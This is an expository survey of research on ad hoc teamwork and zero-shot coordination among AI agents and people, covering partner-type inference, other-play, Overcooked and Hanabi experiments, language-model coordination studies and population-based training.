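STUN helps its partners obtain whatever their behaviour suggests they want, which is dangerous if they want to do harm. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative behaviour by teammates among the field's key assumptions. Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, knew of only one earlier study that dropped this assumption. They consider teams in which an adversary secretly controls one member, for example when equipment from different power plants has to work together.

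An agent that infers what its partner is like can only choose among the explanations its designer has given it. If sabotage is not one of them, its probability stays at zero whatever the partner does. For example, if a partner deliberately dropped a beam, the helper robot tested by Ye and colleagues would have to attribute the drop to a physical limit or a chance error. It would then plan the next task around a weakness the partner does not have.

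Adding sabotage to the list is necessary but may not help quickly. Fujimoto and colleagues note that an agent might have to treat an adversary differently from a partner with little skill, and the two can look alike. Suppose that one partner in 100 is a saboteur, who fails at 90% of critical steps, and that the rest are clumsy and fail at 30%. Each failure triples the odds of sabotage, but after three critical failures in a row the probability is still only 21%. A patient saboteur could also fail no more often than a clumsy partner, but choose the moments when failure does the most damage.

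Newcomers make the problem harder because the agent has no history to judge them by. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest training agents with adversaries among their partners, which requires the designer to decide how common and how varied those adversaries should be. An agent that expects too many will refuse help from honest strangers. Like the agents in the fruit game that worked alone too often, it will then miss goals it could have reached with a partner. Sometimes the agent doesn't need to know whether a partner is an adversary. If a partner keeps dropping its end of a heavy beam, the agent should stop lifting with that partner, whether the cause is malice or a weak arm.

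## Why do agents that succeed in training fail with strangers?

An agent may fail with an honest, capable and well-informed partner because it has only practised with copies of itself. Designers often train agents by self-play, in which copies of the same program try actions together, receive a reward, and become more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Self-play can run for millions of rounds without a person, and it has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker.

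*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success may not carry over to teamwork. In a competitive game, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does no worse than expected if the real one makes mistakes. In the paper's example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In the cooperative version, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner makes the best reply, but the partner replies differently and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

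### Ten levers

Partners can also fail without either making a mistake. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. If every lever is worth 1.0, they can do no better than guess, and each has an expected score of 0.1. In a second version, one lever is worth 0.9 and the other nine are still worth 1.0.

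Two copies of an agent in self-play might happen to match on the fourth lever early in training. The reward makes both more likely to choose it again, and before long they always do. Another pair, trained separately, may settle on the seventh lever in the same way. Each pair earns the maximum, but an agent from one pair will get nothing when matched with an agent from the other. If each pair settles at random on one of the nine levers worth 1.0, agents from different pairs choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average of 0.11.

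The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one with a different prize, so both players can pick it without any agreement. Cutting one prize by a tenth raises what two strangers can expect to earn from 0.1 to 0.9. Self-play never finds this solution because copies of the same agent can agree on any lever and have no reason to accept a smaller prize.

### Other-play and what it assumes

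Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes what the agent practises for. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average reward when one player follows policy π₁ and the other π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂)), taken over every symmetry φ,

where a symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping the fourth and seventh levers. In practice, the training program shuffles the interchangeable labels separately for each player in every round. An agent that always chooses "lever four" then matches its partner one time in nine. An agent that chooses the 0.9 lever matches every time, because no other lever can take its place in the shuffle.

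Other-play requires the designer to supply the symmetries beforehand, and it assumes that the partner's designer used the same rule. Suppose the partner chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Choosing the 0.9 lever then earns 0.9p on average, and choosing a 1.0 lever earns (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is better whenever p is above about 11%, so the agent needs only modest confidence in its partner. But a partner trained by ordinary self-play never chooses that lever, so the other-play agent earns nothing with it, slightly less than it would earn by guessing.

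Hu and colleagues argue that if both designers use other-play, neither can gain by switching to another method. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) calls their proof informal and restates the task as finding the best training method to recommend to players who share no labels. But people usually share labels, so two strangers might both try the leftmost lever, or one with a red handle. In the corridor, other-play would treat left and right as interchangeable and so ignore the habit of keeping right, which is one of the few things a robot can know in advance about the people it meets.

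Hu and colleagues also tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number as they try to lay out five coloured stacks in order, for up to 25 points. The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them.

Agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with separately trained partners. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second". Other-play raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32, and the agents did almost as well as before with their own. Training agents to also predict whether each of their own cards was playable had a similar effect. Combining the two methods raised the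 average with separately trained partners to 22.07.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so testing it only with those agents would have made it look ready to play with strangers.

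### Cooks who will not step aside

Carroll and colleagues had already found a similar problem in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then serve it in a dish for 20 points. The researchers trained separate agents for each of five kitchens, some by self-play, some within a small population of agents, and some with a model that imitated recorded human players.

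Each of 60 people then played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the other two types in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was statistically significant. In some kitchens, these agents and their human partners outscored pairs of humans.

The failures resembled those in the corridor. One kitchen is a ring, and cooks can walk around it in either direction. Self-play agents usually expected everyone to go the same way round for a given part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other.

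Training with the human model helped less with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned how each agent behaved and kept out of its way. If so, judging an agent by the team's score credits it with adjustments that its human partner made.

### Situations the agents had never met

The obvious explanation is that self-play agents learn conventions that people don't share. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with their human model helped simply because it behaved less predictably than a self-play partner and so led the agent into more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, because the agents trained within a population had also done badly.

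Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *OvercookedV2*. They first played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online, including those trained with the human model. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. The agents could carry out every remaining step of the task, but not in that situation.

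Gessler and colleagues then trained ten new agents for each kitchen by ordinary self-play, and another ten by self-play with a wider range of starting positions. To collect these positions, they paired the agents with each other, recorded the games and saved every tenth moment. Each agent went on training only with itself, but began its practice games from the saved moments. The two groups trained for the same number of steps. In two of the five kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with each other. The table shows average scores in the other three.

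| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: other agents | Wider starting positions: own partner | Wider starting positions: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Agents now did much better with partners they had never practised with, so clashing conventions can't explain most of the original failures. The gap between an agent's score with its own partner and its score with others, totalled across the three kitchens, shrank by more than half. It nearly vanished in Forced Coordination, but in the ring, where the cooks can circle in either direction, 71 of the original 118 points remained.

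The saved positions came from games among the same agents that later met in the test. A designer preparing for real strangers has no such recordings, so the experiment is better evidence of why agents fail with strangers than of how to prevent it. The experiment also involved no people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested with 73 participants whether practice in more varied settings helps agents work with human partners.

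The cause matters because wider practice can't fix a true clash of conventions. Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens to show this. In one, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and can reveal it to the other by pressing a button that loses points. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on a counter. They averaged 154 points with their own partner and −55 with other agents, because a cook who misreads the signal keeps delivering the wrong soup. Adding starting positions raised the score with other agents only to −17, and other-play raised it only to 4. Results varied widely between pairs, but no method came close to the scores agents reached with their own partners.

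### When a good score hides poor teamwork

All these experiments judge a team by its score, which can be high even if one partner does most of the work. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measure how much partners depend on each other by counting pairs of actions in which one partner creates a condition that the other's action needs. For example, one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The handover counts as constructive only if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth.

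They tested four agents, COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which other researchers had trained with varied simulated partners instead of by self-play alone. The final study had 31 human participants and used two of Carroll's kitchens. In Counter Circuit, either cook can make soup alone, although passing onions across the middle counter is faster. In Forced Coordination, the cooks must cooperate because neither can make soup alone. Each cell below gives the figure for Counter Circuit first, then the one for Forced Coordination.

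| Agent | Team score | Constructive handovers | Human offers the agent did not take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76, 57 | 1.9, 11.4 | 70%, 38% |
| MEP | 50, 44 | 0.9, 8.7 | 82%, 40% |
| HSP | 41, 61 | 1.4, 12.1 | 81%, 41% |
| FCP | 23, 35 | 1.0, 7.1 | 98%, 37% |

COLE's teams scored more in the kitchen where cooperation was optional than in the one where it was required, with about a sixth as many constructive handovers. Score and handovers were strongly correlated where cooperation was required (0.81) but only weakly where it was optional (0.19). The strong correlation is not very informative, because the score in that kitchen can hardly rise without more handovers. Only one cook can reach the ingredients, so each soup takes four handovers (three onions and a dish). At 20 points per soup, the figures fit about that many.

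The share of offers that partners don't take up is also hard to interpret. Biswas and colleagues count an offer whenever someone puts down an object that the partner could use, but a person may put an onion on the counter just to free their hands. An agent that leaves the onion there may also be doing something equally useful elsewhere.

Their test with a scripted partner answers part of this objection. In Counter Circuit, the scripted cook kept putting onions on the middle counter for the agent to collect, cook and serve. COLE and MEP ignored 89% and 76% of these offers. They still averaged 36 and 43 points, but with fewer than two constructive handovers per game, so they probably fetched most of their onions themselves. HSP and FCP ignored every offer and scored nothing, so they were not doing something more useful instead. Both agents had scored with people in the same kitchen, presumably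 because a person who sees an unused onion will eventually carry it to the pot. A designer who tested an agent only with partners who compensate in this way would not learn how it behaves with a partner who relies on it.

### Language models that do well alone

Language models might avoid these problems, since they learn mainly from human writing and can talk to a partner. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 of them on small mazes drawn as grids of text symbols. Each model first solved mazes alone with the whole map, then alone with two incomplete maps of the same maze, which it had to combine. Each incomplete map hid about half the squares. Finally, two copies of the model received one incomplete map each. They could discuss the maze however they liked but had to agree on every move.

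Half the models were nearly perfect with the whole map. About a third did significantly worse when combining two maps, but nearly all did worse when working with a copy of themselves. Because the two maps held the same information in both cases, the further loss must come largely from working as a pair. Small models derived from larger ones often lost the most.

Even agents with the same training can lack common ground, and a small difference in convention can make them fail. In one case, two copies of Grok 3 described squares by pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column, and neither said so. The first coordinates they exchanged were the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), which are the same in both systems, so they did not reveal the mismatch.

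The opening message had a large effect on the results. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system, confirmed the starting point and asked for the missing squares. When it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Two weak models also did substantially better when o3 wrote the first message and they continued without it.

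Not every model showed the gap, and the automatic marking caused some of it. GPT-5 did almost as well in pairs as alone, even on larger mazes, and its few failures on small mazes occurred because the marking misread its route. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the rules did not clearly forbid but the marking could not handle.

### Newer models and an old mistake

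The newest models in the maze study were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4, all more than a year old. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested later models, but in different games. In one game, the first player sees either a cat or a dog, and the second guesses which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch a light on or leave it off as a free signal, or give up 5 points to remove the wall between them and show the animal. Either player can end the game for a reward of a point or less.

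"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good codes. If the second player always guesses, and p is the chance that both use the same code, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average. Removing the wall always earns 5, so signalling is better only when p is above 75%. With a stranger, p is about 50%, so removing the wall is better.

Hayler and colleagues had five models from late 2025 write programs to play both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 points when one program played both sides, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by other models. They failed with strangers as agents do in the lever game, even though the instructions specified independently developed partners. When models chose their moves directly, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Gemini 3 Pro had noted in its reasoning that neither code was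 better, but chose one anyway.

More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 49% for Grok 4.5 and 74% for Claude Opus 5. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so its partner learned nothing from the light.

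A short written principle to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention raised the programs' average score with other models' programs from −0.51 to 4.46. Like other-play, it works only if the developers on both sides adopt it. It can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the principle, because they could settle on a code as they played. With it, they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

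In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principle, some pairs never crossed because each player waited for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues compare this problem to a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to yield to the other. Waiting works well with human drivers, who usually take the gap, but two cars that follow the same cautious rule can block the road.

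## Can an agent work out what kind of partner it has?

Either Waymo car could have gone first if it had been able to tell that the other tends to wait. Many methods for ad hoc teamwork try to give agents this ability. The agent starts with a list of partner types, each a possible way of behaving, and uses the partner's actions to judge which type fits best. Ye and colleagues' helper robot inferred its partner's physical limits in much the same way.

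### How the inference works

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse a general version of the method:

1. List the possible types. Each type is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. A designer can write these rules by hand or extract them from recordings of earlier partners.
2. Give each type a prior, the probability that the partner is of this type before it has done anything.
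3. Each time the partner acts, multiply each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action.
4. Normalise the results, meaning divide each by their total so that they add up to 1.
5. Choose the action with the best expected result, weighting each type by its probability.

After the partner has taken actions a₁ to aₙ, the probability of a type θ is

P(θ | a₁, …, aₙ) = P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) × … × P(aₙ | θ) / Z,

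where Z is the sum of the same product over all the types on the list.

Suppose a delivery robot watches whether a person yields when they and someone else reach a narrow doorway at the same time. The robot's list has two types, a cautious person who yields 90% of the time and an assertive person who yields 30% of the time, and the robot considers them equally likely at first. The table shows how its beliefs change if the person yields three times in a row.

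| Yields seen | Probability of cautious type | Predicted chance of yielding next time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |

In the last row, the cautious type has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.3645 and the assertive type has a weight of 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.0135, so the probability that the partner is cautious is 0.3645 / (0.3645 + 0.0135) ≈ 0.96.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the partner keeps the same type throughout and the agent's list includes that type with a prior above zero.

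### When no type on the list fits

Suppose the person really yields 60% of the time, so neither type is right. Each yield favours the cautious type by a factor of 3 (0.9/0.3), and each refusal favours the assertive type by a factor of 7 (0.7/0.1). With six yields for every four refusals, the evidence favours the assertive type by an average factor of 7^0.4 / 3^0.6 ≈ 1.13 per observation. This factor compounds, so after 50 observations with 30 yields, the odds are about 390 to 1 and the robot assigns a 99.7% probability to the person being assertive.

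Few runs of 50 contain exactly 30 yields, and a small difference can reverse the conclusion. With 31 yields or fewer, which happens about 66% of the time, the robot is at least 95% sure that the person is assertive. With 33 or more (24% of the time), it is at least 96% sure that the person is cautious. It remains undecided only with exactly 32. The robot therefore becomes confident in a wrong conclusion about 90% of the time.

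A robot that wrongly expects an assertive person will mostly waste time by waiting. Wrongly expecting a cautious person is more dangerous, because the robot then expects a refusal one time in ten when the true rate is four in ten. Suppose the robot is slow and a bump is only seven times as bad as waiting. By the rule from the corridor example, it should go first when the chance of a refusal is below one in seven. If it is wrongly sure that the person is cautious, it will go first every time, at nearly three times the acceptable risk.

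This can happen well before the fiftieth observation. Three yields in a row reduce the predicted chance of a refusal to 12%, which is low enough for the robot to go. A person who yields 60% of the time will produce such a run 22% of the time.

The robot's prediction was correct before it observed the person, because its two types averaged to a 60% chance of yielding. Observing the person made the prediction worse. More data cannot correct this because the calculation only compares the listed types with each other and assigns no probability to all of them being wrong. If the list had also included a type that yields 60% of the time, with a prior of only 1%, the same 30 yields in 50 would have raised that type's probability above 99%, but no designer can list every way a person might behave.

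An agent can at least check whether the type it considers most likely fits the behaviour it has seen. An assertive person, for example, would yield about 15 times in 50 and almost never as many as 30. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that makes this comparison during the interaction, and it was highly accurate in their experiments. If a type fails the test, the agent learns that its predictions are unreliable but not what the partner will do instead. It then needs a fallback action and safety margins that do not depend on the type being right.

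### PLASTIC and imperfect models

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, published in 2016, tackled the problem of missing types with a method called PLASTIC. The standard calculation eliminates a type for good if the partner once does something that the type ruled out, even if the type predicted everything else well. PLASTIC uses a more forgiving update:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (1 − P(action | type))),

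where η is at most 0.5. A type that makes a completely wrong prediction loses no more than half its weight.

Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in a simulated pursuit game in which four predators try to trap a prey on a 20-by-20 grid. PLASTIC controlled one predator, and programs that students had written for a class assignment controlled the other three. The agent had four hand-written models of its teammates, and none of them was correct. But its teams caught the prey 13.36 times per 500 steps, compared with 9.97 when the fourth predator copied its teammates' behavior. In a later test, the agent learned its models by watching other students' teams for 50,000 steps each, and it again did better than a predator that copied its teammates.

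Planning ahead in this way was impractical in simulated robot soccer, which has far more possible situations and actions. Barrett and colleagues instead had the agent learn a separate strategy for playing with each of seven past teams, then use the strategy for whichever team the current players most resembled. The seven teams came from outside the project, six of them from the 2013 RoboCup competition.

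The pursuit results show that a rough match can be good enough when a wrong prediction only wastes time. In the doorway example, the gentler update (η = 0.5) also starts out sensibly, with three yields raising the probability of the cautious type to 76% instead of 96%. But after 30 yields in 50 observations, the robot is about 94% sure that the person is cautious, which is the more dangerous of the two errors. The gentler update delays the robot's mistake without preventing it, and in this case it also changes which mistake the robot makes.

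### When people change their behaviour

A person who waits at a doorway in the morning may push through it when late for a meeting. Albrecht and colleagues show that the standard calculation can handle such changes badly. Suppose one type always takes action A, another always takes action B, and the partner switches between them. Once the agent has seen both actions, each type has probability zero, and the calculation divides zero by zero.

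Adding each type's probabilities over time, instead of multiplying them, avoids this failure but creates another. Suppose a partner always takes action A, and the agent's list of types contains "always A" and "A half of the time". Multiplying makes the agent nearly certain of the correct type, but adding leaves that type's probability at two-thirds however long the agent watches.

Another solution is for the agent to consider only its partner's recent moves, so that it can follow a person who changes style. Li, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, with people playing a game in which one spaceship draws a fortress's fire and the other shoots the fortress while its shield is open. Their agent has a library of 13 strategies for the first role and 11 for the second. It finds the library strategy closest to the person's recent moves, then adopts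 the strategy that worked best with that match in earlier games between agents.

The agent performed 42.3% better than one that switched strategies at random. Random switching is a weak baseline, but the result shows that the matching carried useful information about real people. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the agent's beliefs will become correct.

### An impossibility result

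People also change in response to the agent, which makes the problem harder in principle. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner, even when the partner forgives all mistakes. The theorem applies under these conditions:

- Two players repeat the same game forever, each choosing one of N actions in every round, where N is at least 3.
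- The learner knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the partner's strategy. Only its average payoff in the long run counts.
- The standard of comparison is the best strategy on a finite list, used from the start. In the proof, each strategy on the list repeats one action forever.
- The partner is "open-ended". If the learner commits to any strategy on the list, its expected long-run average will be the same whatever happened before.
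- The partner may follow any open-ended strategy, including one built to exploit the learner's particular method and one that no computer could run.

For every such N there is a game in which, whatever method the learner uses, some open-ended partner keeps its average payoff at least

½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

below the standard, where δ can be any positive number smaller than (N − 2)/N. The game in the proof is the lever game with equally good levers, repeated forever. With ten levers, the shortfall can be close to 0.32 points per round out of a possible 1.

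The partner in the proof thwarts the learner in one of two ways, depending on whether the learner eventually settles on one lever. If it does, the partner chooses at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner would match it on only one lever, chosen because the learner was unlikely to settle there. If the learner never stops experimenting, the partner predicts how long it will stay with each lever and would start to match it only after that, so the learner keeps switching levers just too soon.

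The theorem rules out a guarantee that an agent will learn to cooperate if nothing is assumed about its partner. Anyone who promises such learning therefore has to specify which adaptive partners the promise covers. The theorem does not predict that robots will fail with real people, because people do not plan their behaviour around defeating a robot's learning method. Loftin and Oliehoek also leave open whether a learner that runs on a computer could succeed with every open-ended partner that also runs on one.

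*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) shows that an agent needs to know more about its partners than that they are sensible and work well with each other. Members of a group could open every encounter with a secret handshake, a fixed series of moves from which each learns what the other wants. When a stranger gets the handshake wrong, members switch to a strategy that protects their own interests. A newcomer has no way to deduce the handshake, even though every member is behaving rationally.

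A newcomer can learn how a group's members cooperate by watching them interact. Loftin and colleagues prove that this takes far fewer recorded encounters than learning to imitate the members completely. The newcomer has to copy them only until it and its partner have settled into a good pattern, and can then keep to its part. A partner that learns from its results will either continue the pattern or move to one that works better for it. This suggests recording how people in a building interact before a robot starts work there.

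### Networks that adapt as they play

Recent methods train a neural network to adapt to its partner without an explicit list of partner types. In *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), the network predicts the best next action from a record of the last five games with its partner. The network doesn't change during play, but its predictions do as the record fills up. This is called in-context learning. The training data came from 36 agents, each of which had learned the best response to a simulated partner with its own hidden preferences, such as a cook who dislikes standing still.

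CooT averaged 68.8 points with new simulated partners in five *Overcooked* kitchens, compared with 56.3 for the best alternative. It reached 57% of the score of an agent trained specially for each partner. Thirty-six people then played with CooT and three other agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, and half of them named CooT the best partner.

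CooT needed up to 15 games to reach full performance with a new simulated partner. When Wang and colleagues replaced the partner without warning, CooT took one to six games to recover. It performed worse when it remembered more than five games, probably because older games no longer reflected how the partner was playing. This may be fast enough for a robot that works with the same colleague every day, but it is too slow for an encounter at a doorway that lasts only seconds.

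CooT's training partners do not learn from the agent. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent with partners that do, in a version of *Overcooked* where two cooks must make the same one of three salads without talking. The partners are built in layers, starting with simple programs that each always make the same salad. The next layer is agents that have learned to adapt to those programs. The final agent trains with these adaptive partners, which still respond to what it does but no longer learn new ways of responding. Fixing the partners in this way prevents the two sides from developing a private code during training. It also follows Loftin and Oliehoek's proposal to limit how many steps deep a partner reasons about the agent.

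The layered training raised success with new adaptive partners for all six network designs that Biswas and colleagues tested, from 35–63% to 68–92%. Their own design went from 63% to 82%. The same procedure had produced these partners from different random starting points, so they were new only in a limited sense. The trial with 25 people is stronger evidence. Teams delivered the salad in 79.6% of games with the NestRL agent and 52.0% with the best earlier method. Success rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed about the same with the other agent.

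It is less clear that the NestRL agent succeeds by working out what its partner is like. In simulation, it committed to a salad before its partner in about 80% of games, and when it led, the partner usually followed. The agent had learned to make its choice obvious and let its partner adapt. This often works well with people, as it did for the robots that signalled early in the corridor. But if two agents have both learned to lead, they might both commit and neither adapt, which is the opposite of the Waymo cars' problem.

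### Partners of an unfamiliar kind

CooT and NestRL were both tested with simulated partners from the same kind of training process as their practice partners. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) made the test partners much more different from the practice partners in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They trained networks on records of games with 80 partners that had learned by trial and error, then tested them with partners that followed hand-written rules. The cooks could see only part of the kitchen, the recipe changed after every correct delivery, and wrong deliveries lost points.

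The benchmark tests two general methods for in-context learning. Algorithm Distillation trains a network on records of other agents improving, so that it learns to improve in the same way. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which CooT builds on, learns to predict the best action from a record of earlier play. The table gives the average scores of both methods and of an agent that acted at random.

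| Test | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Neither method was clearly better than acting at random. Scores did not rise over 100 games, so the networks were not learning about their partners as they played. Longer records, larger networks and information about the partner's actions did not solve the problem.

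Many of the points probably came from the partners. The most capable ones could cook and deliver alone, and in most of the familiar kitchens their teams scored between 35 and 40 even when the agent acted at random. With the partners that needed the most help, the two methods did worse than random actions in one wide kitchen, scoring −18.0 and −23.4 compared with 0. Jing and colleagues conclude that the trained agents were actively getting in their partners' way.

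This suggests that CooT's success may depend on new partners resembling its training partners. It doesn't contradict the results for CooT, which learned from the best response to each training partner and played a simpler version of the game. The benchmark was easier than working with people in one respect, because its partners never changed their behaviour.

### The cost of testing a person

An agent can also test its partner instead of waiting for evidence. The robot at the doorway could go first once to see whether the person yields. Suppose again that waiting carries a penalty of 1 and a bump a penalty of 7, and that the person is equally likely to be cautious or assertive. If the robot knew that the person was cautious, it could go first at an average penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, which is 0.3 less than waiting. With an assertive person it should still wait. Knowing the type therefore lowers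 the penalty by an average of 0.15 per encounter.

The loss from finding out is large by comparison. Going first with an unknown person leads to an average loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, which is 1.8 more than waiting. Even if a single test revealed the person's type with certainty, the robot would need 12 more encounters with the same person to make up that extra loss, and in a public building it may never meet them again. The calculation also adds together both sides' losses and benefits, but in practice the person takes most of the risk and the robot's owner gets most of the benefit.

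Testing a partner can also end its cooperation. Albrecht and colleagues describe a partner that cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent fails to cooperate once, the partner stops for good with a probability of either 10% or 50%, depending on its type. The agent can tell the types apart only by deliberately not cooperating. If the partner stops cooperating after the first test, the agent will be 83% sure that the partner is the less forgiving type, and it will never get any more evidence.

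Some tests take much less effort. When NestRL's simulated partners could each make only some of the salads, the agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it. Partners that could use the ingredient fetched a matching one after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. When the partner couldn't use the ingredient, the agent switched to a suitable salad 61% of the time. Only 21% of those games succeeded, but none did when the agent didn't switch.

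Holding an ingredient doesn't commit the agent to anything, and a robot near a doorway can also make a move it can back out of. While still several metres away, it can turn slightly towards the gap and watch whether the person slows down. If the person keeps walking, the robot still has room to stop.

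## Does training with many partners and settings help?

An agent that has practised with many kinds of partner should have less to work out when it meets a stranger at a doorway. Population-based training is meant to provide that practice. The designer first builds a population of simulated partners that behave differently from one another, then trains one agent to get the best average result across them.

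Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this for *Overcooked* with fictitious co-play (FCP). They trained 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points and saved a copy of each before training, at half its final score, and at the end. The separate runs produced different conventions, and saving copies at different stages added a range of skill. The final agent practised with all 96 copies, which no longer learned, so it had to adapt to them.

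Practising with the less skilled copies helped the agent a great deal. An agent that practised only with fully trained partners made 4.7 deliveries per game instead of 10.6 when paired with a model that imitates people, and 1.0 instead of 8.6 when paired with an untrained partner.

In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens. They delivered more soups with the FCP agent than with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with a model of human players, the method Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They also preferred the FCP agent as a partner. These results are weak evidence against using human data, because the human model learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen.

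### What a population can leave out

A varied population may still lack habits that people have. If one self-play run in 50 produces a certain habit, such as passing onions across a counter, there is a 52% chance (0.98³²) that none of 32 runs produces it. Other human habits may never arise in self-play. People in the FCP study moved much less than self-play agents do, and the FCP agent had probably trained with partners that moved so little only because its population included untrained copies. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that more complex games might need an unrealistically large population.

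Selecting partners for variety can exclude a useful strategy. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed a harder kitchen called Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. They tested CoMeDi, which selects partners that work badly with each other but includes a safeguard against sabotage. An onion cook and a tomato cook can leave the kitchen in a state they cannot recover from, so CoMeDi tended not to include both. None of its partners learned to make tomato soup, and the agent trained with them did poorly with people.

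### Generating partners

Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, uses recorded games to create new partners:

1. A neural network converts each recorded game into z, a short list of numbers that represents the player's style.
2. A second network learns to predict the player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. For each practice game, the program draws a new z at random, and the second network plays as a partner with that style.
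4. The agent learns by trial and error to get the highest average score across these partners.

A z between those of two recorded players can produce a partner that combines their habits. In a study with 80 people, GAMMA averaged 88 points in Multi-Strategy Counter when it learned from a population built by MEP, a method that rewards varied actions. An agent that trained directly with the same population averaged 64. But GAMMA could not make up for a strategy missing from the population it learned from. CoMeDi's population had no partners that cooked tomatoes, and GAMMA generated none when it learned from that population.

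Human recordings helped more here than in the FCP study. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the best older method trained with a model of human players. Liang and colleagues adjusted GAMMA with a few dozen human recordings and drew z from the region around them. This version beat the best older method by 43% in Multi-Strategy Counter and by 60% in Counter Circuit.

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so the agent may spend much of its practice with partners it already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, added an adversary, a program that searches for the values of z that give the agent the most trouble. Their method, GOAT, measures trouble as regret:

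regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent.

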